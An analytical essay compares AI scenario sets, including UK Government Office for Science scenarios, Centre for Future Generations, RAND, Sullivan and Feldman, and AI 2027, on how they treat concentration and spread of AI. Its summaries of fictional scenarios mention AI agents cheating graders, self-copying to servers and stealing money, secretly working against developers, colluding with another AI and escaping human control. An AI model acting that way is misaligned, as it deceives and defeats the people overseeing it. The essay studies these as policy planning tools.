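- Access became the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale, along with the dependencies this creates.
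- Security became whether governance could manage risk without making the UK less competitive.
- Adoption became how deeply the system integrates AI, and whether this builds the country's own capability or locks it into a supplier's platform.
- Global cooperation became whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

Labour displacement isn't on the list, though the department did examine effects on the workforce later.

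The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make the conditions more extreme. It asked the same questions of all three, covering readiness, value, sovereignty and competitive position, as well as the health system, social care, patients' experience, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI industry and officials about whether the scenarios were credible and what they might mean for health and care. Analysts anonymised the transcripts, coded them by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios. The published case study describes the method but not which policies failed or what the department changed as a result.

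The department says it chose these three scenarios because they all assume advanced AI. It doesn't mention openness as a reason. Excluding Open Frontier, the only scenario with wide distribution, was probably a side effect of selecting for capability, since Open Frontier has the lowest capability score. The same rule could have kept Unpredictable Advanced AI if the department had used the first edition. In the second edition, selecting for capability also limited who would have AI, and the department's three scenarios score 3, 1 and 2 for distribution.

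Of the three scenarios the department selected, Take-Off scores 5 for capability, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3. Only the latter two allow a comparison of more and less concentrated AI at equal capability, and that comparison has all the complications described above.

Open Frontier would have been useful for the department's own questions about dependence, because it presents a choice between supplier lock-in and security risk more clearly than any of the three scenarios the department chose. In that future, open-weight models are cheap to use and adapt, which could make organisations less reliant on any one supplier's platform. But many of the leading systems are Chinese, so a hospital might avoid lock-in to an American company but then have to worry about the security of a Chinese model.

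The department also left out Slow Burn, so it used neither of the two scenarios in which public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare. It may have done this deliberately, since testing every strategy against five scenarios takes time and it expected advanced AI anyway. But even if AI is highly capable, a health strategy can fail because patients or staff refuse to use it.

The new definitions overlap on supplier dependence, which now comes up under access, under adoption as lock-in, and under cooperation as the choice between building and buying. A single long contract with an American cloud company could change all three factors at once. The department made the factors more relevant to its work but probably also harder to tell apart.

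### Other documented uses

Officials at the Government Office for Science say that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The 2026 edition lists 13 government bodies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, that took part in workshops to develop the scenarios, but this doesn't show that they went on to use them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the Office's advice to departments but gives no example of a department that has followed it. The claim of wide use may well be true, since departments often don't publish internal planning work, but it doesn't tell outsiders how any department handled access.

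The Government Office for Science commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how members of the public saw the first edition's five scenarios and what worried them. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors such as capability. The Office warns that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Every scenario that scored 4 or 5 for safety also had controlled access, so anyone who preferred the safer futures had to prefer the closed ones. The finding is therefore good evidence that people want safe AI, but it isn't evidence of whether they want a few companies to control it.

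The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes four futures in *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*. They vary in how widely people adopt AI agents and how capable those agents are. Four scenarios are enough to cover every combination of high and low for two factors, which would let the ICO compare high and low adoption at the same level of capability. Using only these two factors leaves out ownership, which could matter a great deal for who holds people's personal data.

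In July 2026 the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee warned that Britain lacks sovereign capabilities in AI and other key technologies, and that foreign powers could cut off its scientists "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee pointed to recent American restrictions. The day before it published its report, Oxford researchers told MPs that the UK couldn't count on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to…*, 2026). Their concern is similar to the Office's outlook for Take-Off, but a foreign government could restrict access at any level of capability.

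### Should factors that move together do so on the page?

The Office could reply that the conditions in a believable future have to be consistent with each other, so scenario writers can't freely change one and hold the rest fixed, as a scientist can in an experiment. If more capable AI tends to be more concentrated, a set that varied capability and concentration independently would include worlds that won't happen, and officials would waste time preparing for them.

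With five scenarios, at most four axes can vary and all be uncorrelated with one another. The Office has six, so some were bound to be correlated. It is more reasonable to ask whether the Office chose the right ones to keep uncorrelated.

The reply is strongest where one factor causes the other. In Open Frontier, users can remove the safeguards from open models, which is partly why security is worse. A version of Open Frontier with perfect security would leave out a consequence of openness that a department needs to consider. Similarly, if the best systems require computing power that only two companies can afford, high capability limits the number of builders.

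The comparison is weaker where a third factor causes both openness and tension. In Open Frontier, the conflict reduces the supply of chips, which encourages businesses to use open models, and also worsens relations between countries. This could easily happen, but a team that blames openness for all of the tension might support restrictions on open models that would do nothing about the conflict.

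The reply fails where the link depends on somebody's decision. In Take-Off, the best AI is hard to get partly because developers stop publishing weights and the US government keeps new systems for itself before sharing them with allies. High capability makes neither inevitable. The developers could publish their weights, or Washington could allow a general release on the first day. The restrictions that worried MPs show that a government can change who has access to a model without changing how good the model is. A set that always pairs the most capable AI with narrow access presents these decisions as facts about the technology. Britain may not make these decisions, but it still has to prepare for either outcome.

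The Government Office for Science treats the link as only a tendency. In its evidence annex, it adds that start-ups catching up with the largest companies when progress slows "has not been the case in other markets". These reservations are a good reason to include at least one scenario that goes against the usual pairing, as the first edition did.

Departments can make such a scenario themselves, since the Office encourages them to write their own narratives and test shocks. A team could add the first edition's wildcard, a leak of the leading company's models, to Take-Off. Capability would stay at 5 and the US-China rivalry would at first be just as intense, but anyone with enough chips could run the system. Security would presumably get worse. The team could then compare its plans in the two versions and attribute any differences to the change in access.

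## Grids that cross concentration with speed or geopolitics

A grid is the simplest way to vary who has AI while holding another factor fixed. It uses two uncertain factors as axes and has a scenario for each corner. If the axes are concentration and speed, two of the scenarios have slow progress, one with many developers and one with few. Comparing them shows the effect of concentration when progress is slow, and comparing the other two shows its effect when progress is fast. The UK scenarios spread five stories over five or six axes, so no pair isolates concentration as cleanly.

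The scenario writers then work out the rest of each world from its corner of the grid, including whether investors keep paying for larger models and whether a foreign ministry has a second supplier. A position on the grid rarely settles such questions. For example, many developers could mean cheap services, or hacking tools for anyone who wants them, and the writers have to decide which. This is probably the method's most serious weakness, because readers see two labelled factors and may not notice the dozens that the writers filled in by judgement.

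A two-axis grid also shows few combinations. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, but a grid can show only four. The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis, the elimination method that the UK also used, because it can handle more dimensions than "simple two-axis frameworks". The axes of a grid may also affect each other. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) concede that their two axes are not fully independent. For example, cheap training makes it harder for one country to dominate, and one country's export controls can keep development concentrated.

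Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman offer a reasonable defence of such grids in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in January 2026 and the website Kritik Bakis republished. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) accept that reality is messier than a diagram and that any axis could be a spectrum. But they think two-valued axes make planning easier, and that officials can handle the cases in between by assigning probabilities along each axis. Filling in the grid also forces people to confront hidden assumptions. This defence answers the complaint about extremes fairly well. It does less for the complaint about judgement, since neither a probability nor an extra axis shows what the scenario writers assumed inside each cell.

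### Five scenarios on two loose axes

The Centre for Future Generations used its grid mainly to display scenarios it had built another way. It looked for pairs and triplets of answers to discard from the 512 combinations, and it lists four. As in the UK method, each discarded pair removes a quarter of the combinations, while a triplet removes an eighth. Applied strictly, with the overlaps counted once, the four leave

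512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The 5/8 covers two pairs that share a factor. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations by similarity into about ten types of future, so most of the narrowing was a matter of judgement. After feedback from experts, the ten became five scenarios with two endings each.

The Centre for Future Generations discarded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considers these futures unlikely. But a government deciding whether to restrict open models needs to consider such a future to see what would be lost if a restriction turned out to be unnecessary. The Centre also lists the excluded pair as powerful open models with failed guardrails, which is the opposite of the case it describes leaving out.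 And it defines the guardrails factor only for closed models and biological design tools, so the factor doesn't record whether people misuse open models.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* defines progress on the finished grid as fast if automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off into narrower systems. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. Özcan and colleagues warn that each scenario's position is approximate, but the narratives suggest roughly the following.

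| Scenario | Speed | Growth of the largest training run over three years | Who builds the leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | 5 times | Many companies, with a European one close behind the leaders |
| Big AI | Gradual | 14 times | A handful of American companies |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 21 times | Three leading American companies and Chinese rivals, later a few licensed firms |
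| Arms Race | Fast | 23 times | Two state-backed projects, one American and one Chinese |
| Take-off | Fast | 31 times | Two leaders, then many others as open models spread |

The growth figures come from rates in the Centre's quantitative appendix. In Plateau, for example, training compute grows 2.5-fold in the first year, and a slowdown factor of 0.7 then shrinks the growth rate each year, which gives 2.5 × 1.75 × 1.225 ≈ 5.4. This assumes that the factor multiplies the rate itself and ignores the Centre's adjustments for particular events. The scenarios' order by compute growth matches their stories, though the Centre warns that more compute doesn't translate directly into more capability. The underlying numbers are also not fully consistent, since Take-off assumes that training compute grows more than fivefold a year, while the appendix gives it a growth factor of 3.5.

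The concentration axis is harder to define, because none of the five scenarios has a single dominant developer. Big AI has several companies and Arms Race has two governments. Only one of the ten endings, Loss of Control, ends with a single actor, an AI system that other AI systems build to replace themselves. The centralised side of the grid therefore covers both a private oligopoly and a pair of rival state projects. A competition authority might be able to act against the oligopoly, but it would have little power over the state projects.

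Plateau and Big AI come closest to a matched pair, since both have gradual progress but differ in concentration. They also differ in returns to scale. In Plateau, larger training runs stop producing much better models, so small developers catch up and investors lose interest in giant data centres. In Big AI, computing power drives progress, so the companies that have it pull ahead. Returns to scale affect both capability and concentration, so comparing the scenarios can't separate the two.

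### Plateau's two endings

The two Plateau endings share one history until mid-2027. Progress stalls in late 2026 as good training data runs short and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. (No such stall has happened, so at least the story's dates are wrong.) Developers meanwhile get better at distillation, which compresses a large model into a small one, so capable systems run on phones and laptops. Some companies publish the weights of older or smaller models, and local communities adapt them to their own languages. FrontierAI, the fictional market leader, then bets on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used.

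In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run disappoints. AI shares collapse, start-ups fold, and only the biggest companies are well placed to survive. Open models still keep prices low, and Özcan and colleagues write that by 2029 AI "feels truly democratised". The market therefore has fewer suppliers but wider access, and a single axis from one developer to many can't show both.

In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later OmniAI, an American company known for publishing its weights, has an agent about as good. OmniAI publishes the weights but, because it is worried about misuse, withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections meant to stop users from retraining the model for harm. Volunteers soon write their own agent software. By December 2027 a research collective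 has broken the protections without making the model worse, and uncensored copies circulate. Ransomware hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Their limit is well below the largest public models of mid-2026 in the same story, which used over 10^27, so the ban covers much more than the frontier. It doesn't affect copies already online. Closed companies then sell cyber defence to small firms that have to buy it, and some of the money from AI shifts back to those companies.

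The amount of openness differs between these endings, so they don't test what follows from a given amount, though they appear to. In A Bright Winter, the public weights belong to old or small models, while in Decentralised Mayhem they belong to a model as capable as the best closed one. AI is also much more capable overall in Decentralised Mayhem, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks came from open weights or from AI having become good enough to hack. A third ending, in which the run succeeds and OmniAI keeps its weights private, would have separated these two explanations.

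Even so, the two scenarios could change a decision about whether to ban the publication of large models. A ban would raise prices in A Bright Winter for little benefit, but it might have prevented most of the damage in Decentralised Mayhem. The result of FrontierAI's run shows which future is coming, but OmniAI has a rival model ready four months later, and few legislatures could draft and pass a law in that time. A government that took the scenarios seriously would therefore want rules in place beforehand that apply only once a model passes some test of capability. Such rules would respond more to what the models can do than to how many people have them.

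### Big AI in two versions

Big AI begins with five strong American companies, three of them evenly matched. In the version on the Centre's website, OmniAI releases an agent that lags behind closed rivals and, under pressure from investors, stops publishing its best models. Deepfakes made with open models target the President. Executives from the large companies, including OmniAI, tell the White House that publishing weights is dangerous, and officials draft restrictions. Critics in the story call this regulatory capture, and they have a point, since the companies asking for the restrictions gain from them.

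Both endings then set a limit of 10^26 operations, but they apply it to different activities.

| | The Agent Economy | Silicon Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What the US restricts | Releasing large open models | Hosting training runs for large open models on cloud services |
| Reach | American law, with European development continuing | Worldwide, backed by the threat of tighter chip controls |
| European response | Publicly funded models must have open weights | Tougher enforcement of EU technology law |
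| Alternative supplier | NimbusAI, a European company, and community models | None that can match the American companies |
| American companies in Europe | One of five leaves | Two suspend operations, and the other three later threaten to follow |

In The Agent Economy, slightly inferior open agents are enough to keep the market competitive, because dissatisfied customers can switch to them. In Silicon Blackmail, customers have no alternative to the three remaining companies, which hint that they will leave unless Brussels weakens its rules. The Commission refuses, and the companies start pausing their services. The contrast is useful for a European government because it shows that the effect of a limit on training compute depends on who enforces it and where. Europe could still train its own model under a ban on release, but not under a ban on hosting if it rents its computing power from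 American companies.

NimbusAI's success depends on the narrower restriction, but also on a new European data centre nearing completion and one very large training run going well. Because both the restriction and the data centre help Europe in The Agent Economy, a reader can't tell from it whether building the data centre or lobbying Washington would help more.

The version by Özcan and colleagues has the same title and names for the endings but a different story. In both endings, three American companies hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced systems by mid-2027. The Agent Economy is now about work, with AI agents doing an estimated 40% of American cognitive work by 2029. In Silicon Blackmail, the companies use their position to threaten first the EU, which weakens its proposed data rules, and then US states that want to audit AI used in hiring.

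The website and the paper use the same name for two different experiments. On the website, the endings vary diffusion itself, since Europe has an alternative in only one of them. In the paper, the shared story fixes the concentration, and the endings explore its possible consequences. The paper's design is tidier because the grid varies who has AI and the branches vary what follows. But the website's version is probably more useful to a minister, since it shows a concentrated market becoming less concentrated. Citations of "Silicon Blackmail" should specify the version, because the EU gives in to the companies in one and refuses in the other.

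### The three fast scenarios

In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer shuts it down. In response, the United States and China bar their companies from publicly releasing more capable models and ban open models above 10^27 operations. The endings then address ownership and access separately.

In Licensed Utopia, a few licensed companies may build the most advanced systems, but they pay a 25% tax that treaty members divide according to population and development needs. Few scenarios in any set separate so clearly who develops AI from who shares in the profit. In Unstable Pause, the ban on release stays in place, and safety researchers outside the United States and China can test their ideas only on older models, which may not be sophisticated enough to deceive anyone. Restricting access therefore makes the technology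 less safe, the opposite of what happens in Decentralised Mayhem. But access explains only part of the difference between Unstable Pause and Licensed Utopia, because researchers in Licensed Utopia also make a technical breakthrough that those in Unstable Pause don't.

In Arms Race, having a model's weights is not enough to stay competitive. China steals the weights of several American systems and has fully caught up in capability by June 2027, but it struggles to run the models efficiently on its own chips. Within a year it is behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how. In Hot War, China invades Taiwan and both sides bomb data centres. In Multipolar World, a nuclear standoff ends in a truce. The EU helps to monitor the truce and argues that it needs its own advanced AI to do so. The number of powers with such systems rises from two to three, while ordinary businesses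 lose access because governments can't distinguish commercial use from banned training.

In Take-off, many actors have highly capable AI, a future missing from the second UK edition. FrontierAI publishes a model that it calls artificial general intelligence, already five months behind its internal systems, and the Chinese company UnboundAI responds with open models of its own. UnboundAI later publishes two of the three sizes of its superintelligent system because it prefers the risks of openness to American dominance. Terrorists use an altered copy of one to design a virus, which kills a few people before a lockdown contains it. The Centre for Future Generations added a more distributed ending to this scenario after real Chinese developers released competitive open models.

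Take-off's two endings, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, depend on whether AI systems have goals compatible with human welfare. Both start from the same spread of models and the same capability level, so they come closer than Plateau's endings to showing two outcomes of one world. But the outcome has little to do with diffusion. A government that had restricted open weights in 2028 might have prevented the terrorist attack without making Loss of Control any less likely.

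### Centralisation against geopolitical outcome

Pavel and colleagues cross the number of developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the outcome for the United States. They define AGI as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. They looked for high-impact futures, including improbable ones, so the set isn't meant to show what is likely.

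| | Helps the United States | Helps its adversaries | Weakens both | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

RAND's grid crosses a cause, the degree of centralisation, with an effect, the geopolitical outcome, whereas an ordinary grid crosses two causes. The report calls the degree of centralisation "a crucial determinant" of the outcome, and the experts interviewed for it often held the same view. They may be right, but the grid doesn't support this view, because the report has a scenario for every cell and all four outcomes therefore appear in both rows.

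The assumptions behind each scenario explain its outcome. In the two scenarios that help the United States, the balance between attack and defence explains why only one centralises AI development. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, AI favours neither attack nor defence, so companies in several allied countries can develop it freely while their governments keep chips from rivals. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and keeps everyone else more than a year behind. An official deciding whether to let AI spread to allies should therefore watch this balance, although the grid has no axis for it.

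The rows also group very different scenarios. The decentralised row includes both Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier. In Cold War 2, two countries are at the frontier, since AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap enough for criminals and political radicals to run. Export controls could matter a great deal in the first scenario but have already failed in the second. The AGI Coup is in the one-developer row, although it has a few companies racing each other, and their AI systems work together to escape human control. In Authoritarian Advantage, China's lead comes from using AI across its economy and selling surveillance systems abroad, which depends more on adoption than on who develops the best model.

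Pavel and colleagues treat government–industry relations as a related variable, which they include where it seems important. The New '90s, for example, puts private developers under direct government control, but the report doesn't compare degrees of state control across its scenarios. It also doesn't recommend policies, and is better used as a list of assumptions to monitor. Planners could take one, such as the assumption that training stays expensive, and ask which of their plans would fail if it proved false.

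### How easily rivals can catch up

Sullivan and Feldman distinguish eight worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions with two possible answers each. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability and able to improve itself, or remain "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. The second is whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate.

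The second question represents diffusion well because it concerns how AI spreads, and it applies whether one counts companies or countries. Rivals can catch up easily if they can steal weights, learn new methods quickly or train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, but will struggle if the lead depends on chips, expertise and data they can't reproduce. Analysts can also observe, with some delay, how long rivals take to match a new system.

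The set includes all eight worlds, so each axis has four pairs of worlds that differ only on that axis. Two of the four pairs that differ only in ease of copying are among the four worlds with superintelligence.

| | Hard to catch up | Easy to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| China racing | World One: possible emergency national project, chip controls as tight as enforcement allows | World Three: cyber, biological and infrastructure defence come first, and chip controls may achieve little |
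| China not racing | World Two: guard the lead, share it selectively with allies | World Four: brief lead, to spend on blocking others or on strengthening defences |

World One and World Three show more clearly than any other pair in these grids how a difference between scenarios can change a policy decision. The pace of progress and China's strategy are the same in both, but AI is hard to copy in World One and easy to copy in World Three. If Washington has to choose, Sullivan and Feldman favour guarding its lead in World One and preparing the country for widely available AI in World Three. They also consider merging American development into one project. In World One they treat this as a serious option, though it would lose the benefit of several laboratories trying different approaches. In World Three they see little security value in it, because rivals would soon copy whatever the project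 built.

Profits also shift where AI models are easy to copy. Many companies that build leading models fail, and those with better business models survive. A country could then have the best laboratories while most of the money goes elsewhere.

The axis hides one distinction that matters for policy. Copying might be easy because China has a full alternative to American chips, or because the methods leak. Chip controls are almost useless in the first case, but in the second they can still delay copying. The grid puts both cases in the same half, so an official responsible for export controls would have to separate them.

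The three questions also affect one another, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. American export controls can make catching up harder, so the policy being tested partly determines which world Washington is in. China's choice to race depends on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how easily it could catch up. China isn't racing in World Two, but Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. World Two may therefore be too short-lived to plan for, except as the first stage of World One.

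The matrix has no axis for ownership. Washington doesn't own the leading laboratories, and the essay discusses a national project as a response to some worlds. This makes sense for the American government, which can choose whether to start one. A British or Brazilian government might need to treat that choice as an uncertainty, since American nationalisation could change its access to AI in any of the eight worlds.

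### Decentralisation as a goal

AI Pathways, from the Foresight Institute, also covers concentration, but it uses two scenarios rather than a grid. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them as alternatives to the usual stories about general AI, short timelines or centralised control. In the Tool AI pathway, powerful systems help people without acting much on their own. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on protection against attack.

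The d/acc scenario assumes decentralisation and explores what such a world would look like in practice and what would have to happen to bring it about. It can't show whether decentralisation is a good idea, because it also assumes defensive technologies and resilient institutions. No companion scenario combines the same defences with a few dominant companies, or poor defences with many developers. The Take-off and Wild Frontier stories come close to the latter, and a planner might reasonably read them alongside d/acc.

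The Tool AI and d/acc pathways differ in more than decentralisation. Tool AI limits what the systems do by themselves, whoever owns them. A passage from that scenario, quoted in the discussion under the launch post, describes public funds that hold shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. This spreads ownership of the profits, whether or not the number of developers changes. A passage from d/acc describes the risk that rich communities could afford backup energy systems while poor ones stayed exposed to power failures, so access can be unequal even in a scenario designed to favour decentralisation.

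The institute lists 13 contributors for each pathway, with nobody on both lists, so some of the contrast may reflect who was asked. It also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn milestones from both futures into questions that anyone can try to predict. Readers can use these to notice whether the d/acc milestones are starting to happen, but they would still need a centralised version of the same future to judge whether to help bring d/acc about.

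## AI 2027: the spread of AI as a fixed assumption of one story

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is the best known of the stories to which the Foresight Institute's pathways are an alternative. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The story follows one course of events until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. At least until the split, it presents only one set of developers and one set of gaps between them, whereas a grid shows futures with few developers alongside futures with many.

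This is partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict what would happen. They wrote each period by asking what would follow the previous one, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A forecaster picks the most likely value for each unknown, whereas a planner wants to see at least two. Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, but they give no such range for how far China trails.

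### One company and one national project

The leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. It sells Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, but in January 2027 it keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Agent-3 follows in March and outperforms the best human programmers, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version to the public in July. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company.

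In China, the government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by a company called DeepCent, and by August 2027 the collective uses almost all of the country's AI computing power.

The US government gets involved more slowly. The Department of Defense contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. The following February, officials discuss nationalising the company, but the President listens to advisers from the technology industry and decides against it. After China obtains Agent-2 that month, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. In October the *New York Times* publishes a leaked memo about Agent-4, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. OpenBrain remains privately owned, but its owners no longer decide alone how to use its models.

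The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it keeps using Agent-4, and the AI designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the government's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The AI that replaces both of them kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans, mostly a small group of Americans, stay in control.

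### A lag that one theft resets

The table shows how far DeepCent trails at each stage, and who can use OpenBrain's best system.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | Access to OpenBrain's best system |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | Public customers, through Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | About six months | A group of 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 US officials |
| February 2027 | None for the stolen model | The same group, with added security |
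| August 2027 | Two months | OpenBrain and US officials, with limited access for Five Eyes allies |
| October 2027, before the vote | Two months | OpenBrain's own research operation |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months | OpenBrain, and from December senior officials and members of Congress |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | OpenBrain, merged with its main American rivals |

The six-month lag is an estimate of the gap between the two countries' best systems, including unreleased ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but they think the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. Release dates would therefore give a shorter lag than their estimate.

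China closes the gap in a single step by stealing Agent-2's weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement on security, also puts the lag at around six months until then. Russia tries to steal the model too but fails. It does get some research secrets, but has little use for them because it has no leading AI project of its own. Theft therefore spreads AI only to a country that already has the laboratories and chips to use it, much as in the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race scenario.

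DeepCent soon falls behind again because it has far less computing power and progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace. If OpenBrain progressed at a constant speed, six months at half its pace would leave DeepCent three months behind. The lag is shorter because OpenBrain keeps accelerating, so a larger part of its progress falls in the most recent weeks, and because a spy is still passing research secrets to DeepCent.

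China's lag behind OpenBrain is shorter in months in August 2027 than it was before the theft, but it represents more research progress. In mid-2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 to 2 times faster than it would be without AI, so a six-month lag amounts to 9 to 12 months of ordinary progress. By summer 2027 the research is at least 10 times faster, so a two-month lag amounts to 20 months or more.

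*AI 2027* models the spread of AI as a single theft, which also makes it look more all-or-nothing than it probably is. Anthropic's two scenarios depend partly on whether Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which would let them catch up gradually. A government guided by *AI 2027* might concentrate on guarding the weights and overlook this gradual catch-up.

### What a two-month lead costs

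OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until it understands what is wrong with it. The main argument against this is that DeepCent is two months behind, so China would have the best AI if OpenBrain stopped for longer than that. Officials expect small differences in AI to produce large differences in military power.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, which speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December the two countries have systems of similar capability, so the two-month delay has used up OpenBrain's entire lead. If the theft had failed and DeepCent had still been six months behind, the same delay would have left OpenBrain about four months ahead. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's more favourable scenario, the committee would hardly have faced a dilemma.

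The theft therefore determines how much there is to lose by being cautious, so a reader who thinks it unlikely should also think the choice in October is less agonising than it is in the story.

However, a larger lead might not have changed the committee's vote. In the race ending, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind by November, and China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The same people treat both a narrow lead and a growing lead as reasons not to stop. This is believable, and it suggests that politics inside Washington matters at least as much as the size of the lead.

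### What the endings let a reader compare

The two endings share every event up to the committee's vote, which is 6–4 for continuing in one and 6–4 for slowing down in the other, so only two members change sides. The lags, the computing power and the number of developers are identical at that moment. The set therefore can't be used to compare degrees of diffusion, which would require at least two scenarios that differ in it. A reader can use the set to consider what a government should do with a two-month lead, but not how the answer would change with a one-year lead or with five companies tied for first.

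Ownership differs between the two endings after the vote. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this in return for seats in the new structure, whose committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. No such merger takes place in the race ending.

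The merger allows the slowdown to succeed. After losing its lead, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. But AI 2027 has no third ending with a slowdown and no merger, or a merger and no slowdown. Because the scenario doesn't separate the effects of concentration from those of caution, someone who prefers the slowdown ending could take it as an argument for either.

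The comparison has another weakness, which Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the race ending by asking what was most plausible, but wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely lead to humans remaining in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but the good outcome isn't evidence for that, because they chose it in advance.

Access to AI barely differs between the two endings of AI 2027. In both, the public gets a superhuman AI around the middle of 2028, and people lose their jobs while the economy grows very fast. The endings differ in who controls the AI. Nobody does in the race ending, and the committee does in the slowdown ending. By 2029 in the slowdown ending, most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones, but wealth inequality has soared and a very small group directs the systems.

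AI 2027 gives officials outside the United States and China less to compare. Britain had an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3 until August 2027. European leaders demand a pause in October, and in the slowdown ending some call for an independent AI effort, but Europe's capabilities remain insufficient. No decision by any of these governments changes the outcome in either ending.

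### The missing open models

Critics have argued that leaving open-weight models out of such a story is untenable. Their argument has several premises:

- Capable open-weight models already exist, and some developers are committed to publishing more. Stopping them would require laws and enforcement around the world, which would take years, so a story in which they disappear needs to explain why.
- An open model can be dangerous even if it trails the best closed ones, because nobody can withdraw it or control how people use it. The danger depends on what the model can do and not on its rank.
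- Open models reach people whom a company would refuse to serve. North Korea could never train a leading model, but it has skilled hackers who could use one that is a year old.
- If the leading companies slow down, the world spends longer with dangerous open models and without the superhuman systems that might protect it.

The critics conclude that a believable story about the next few years can't treat open models as a trivial detail, but they don't ask for open models to be the main plot.

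Open models appear only briefly in AI 2027. In the story's early 2026, several public systems match Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model of late 2025, and one of them has open weights. This implies that open models lag the public frontier by a few months, which is consistent with the three-month lag that the Government Office for Science reported in June 2026. Later in the story, open source comes up only in the slowdown ending, where activists talk about it.

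Dean gives part of the missing explanation. He expects Chinese developers to remain open while they trail, because they gain more from sharing ideas than they lose. Once the stolen model brings them near the frontier, they have secrets worth keeping and fear sabotage, so they stop sharing. This plausibly explains why China's best new models stay private from 2027, but not what happens to models people have already downloaded, or why every developer in other countries would stop sharing too.

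AI 2027 argues that dangerous open models would come later than closed ones and would then face far stronger defenders. If an open model that can help design a virus appears when governments have superhuman AI, they should be able to detect an attack and produce a treatment. Fast progress strengthens this argument, because a fixed lag in months then means a growing gap in capability.

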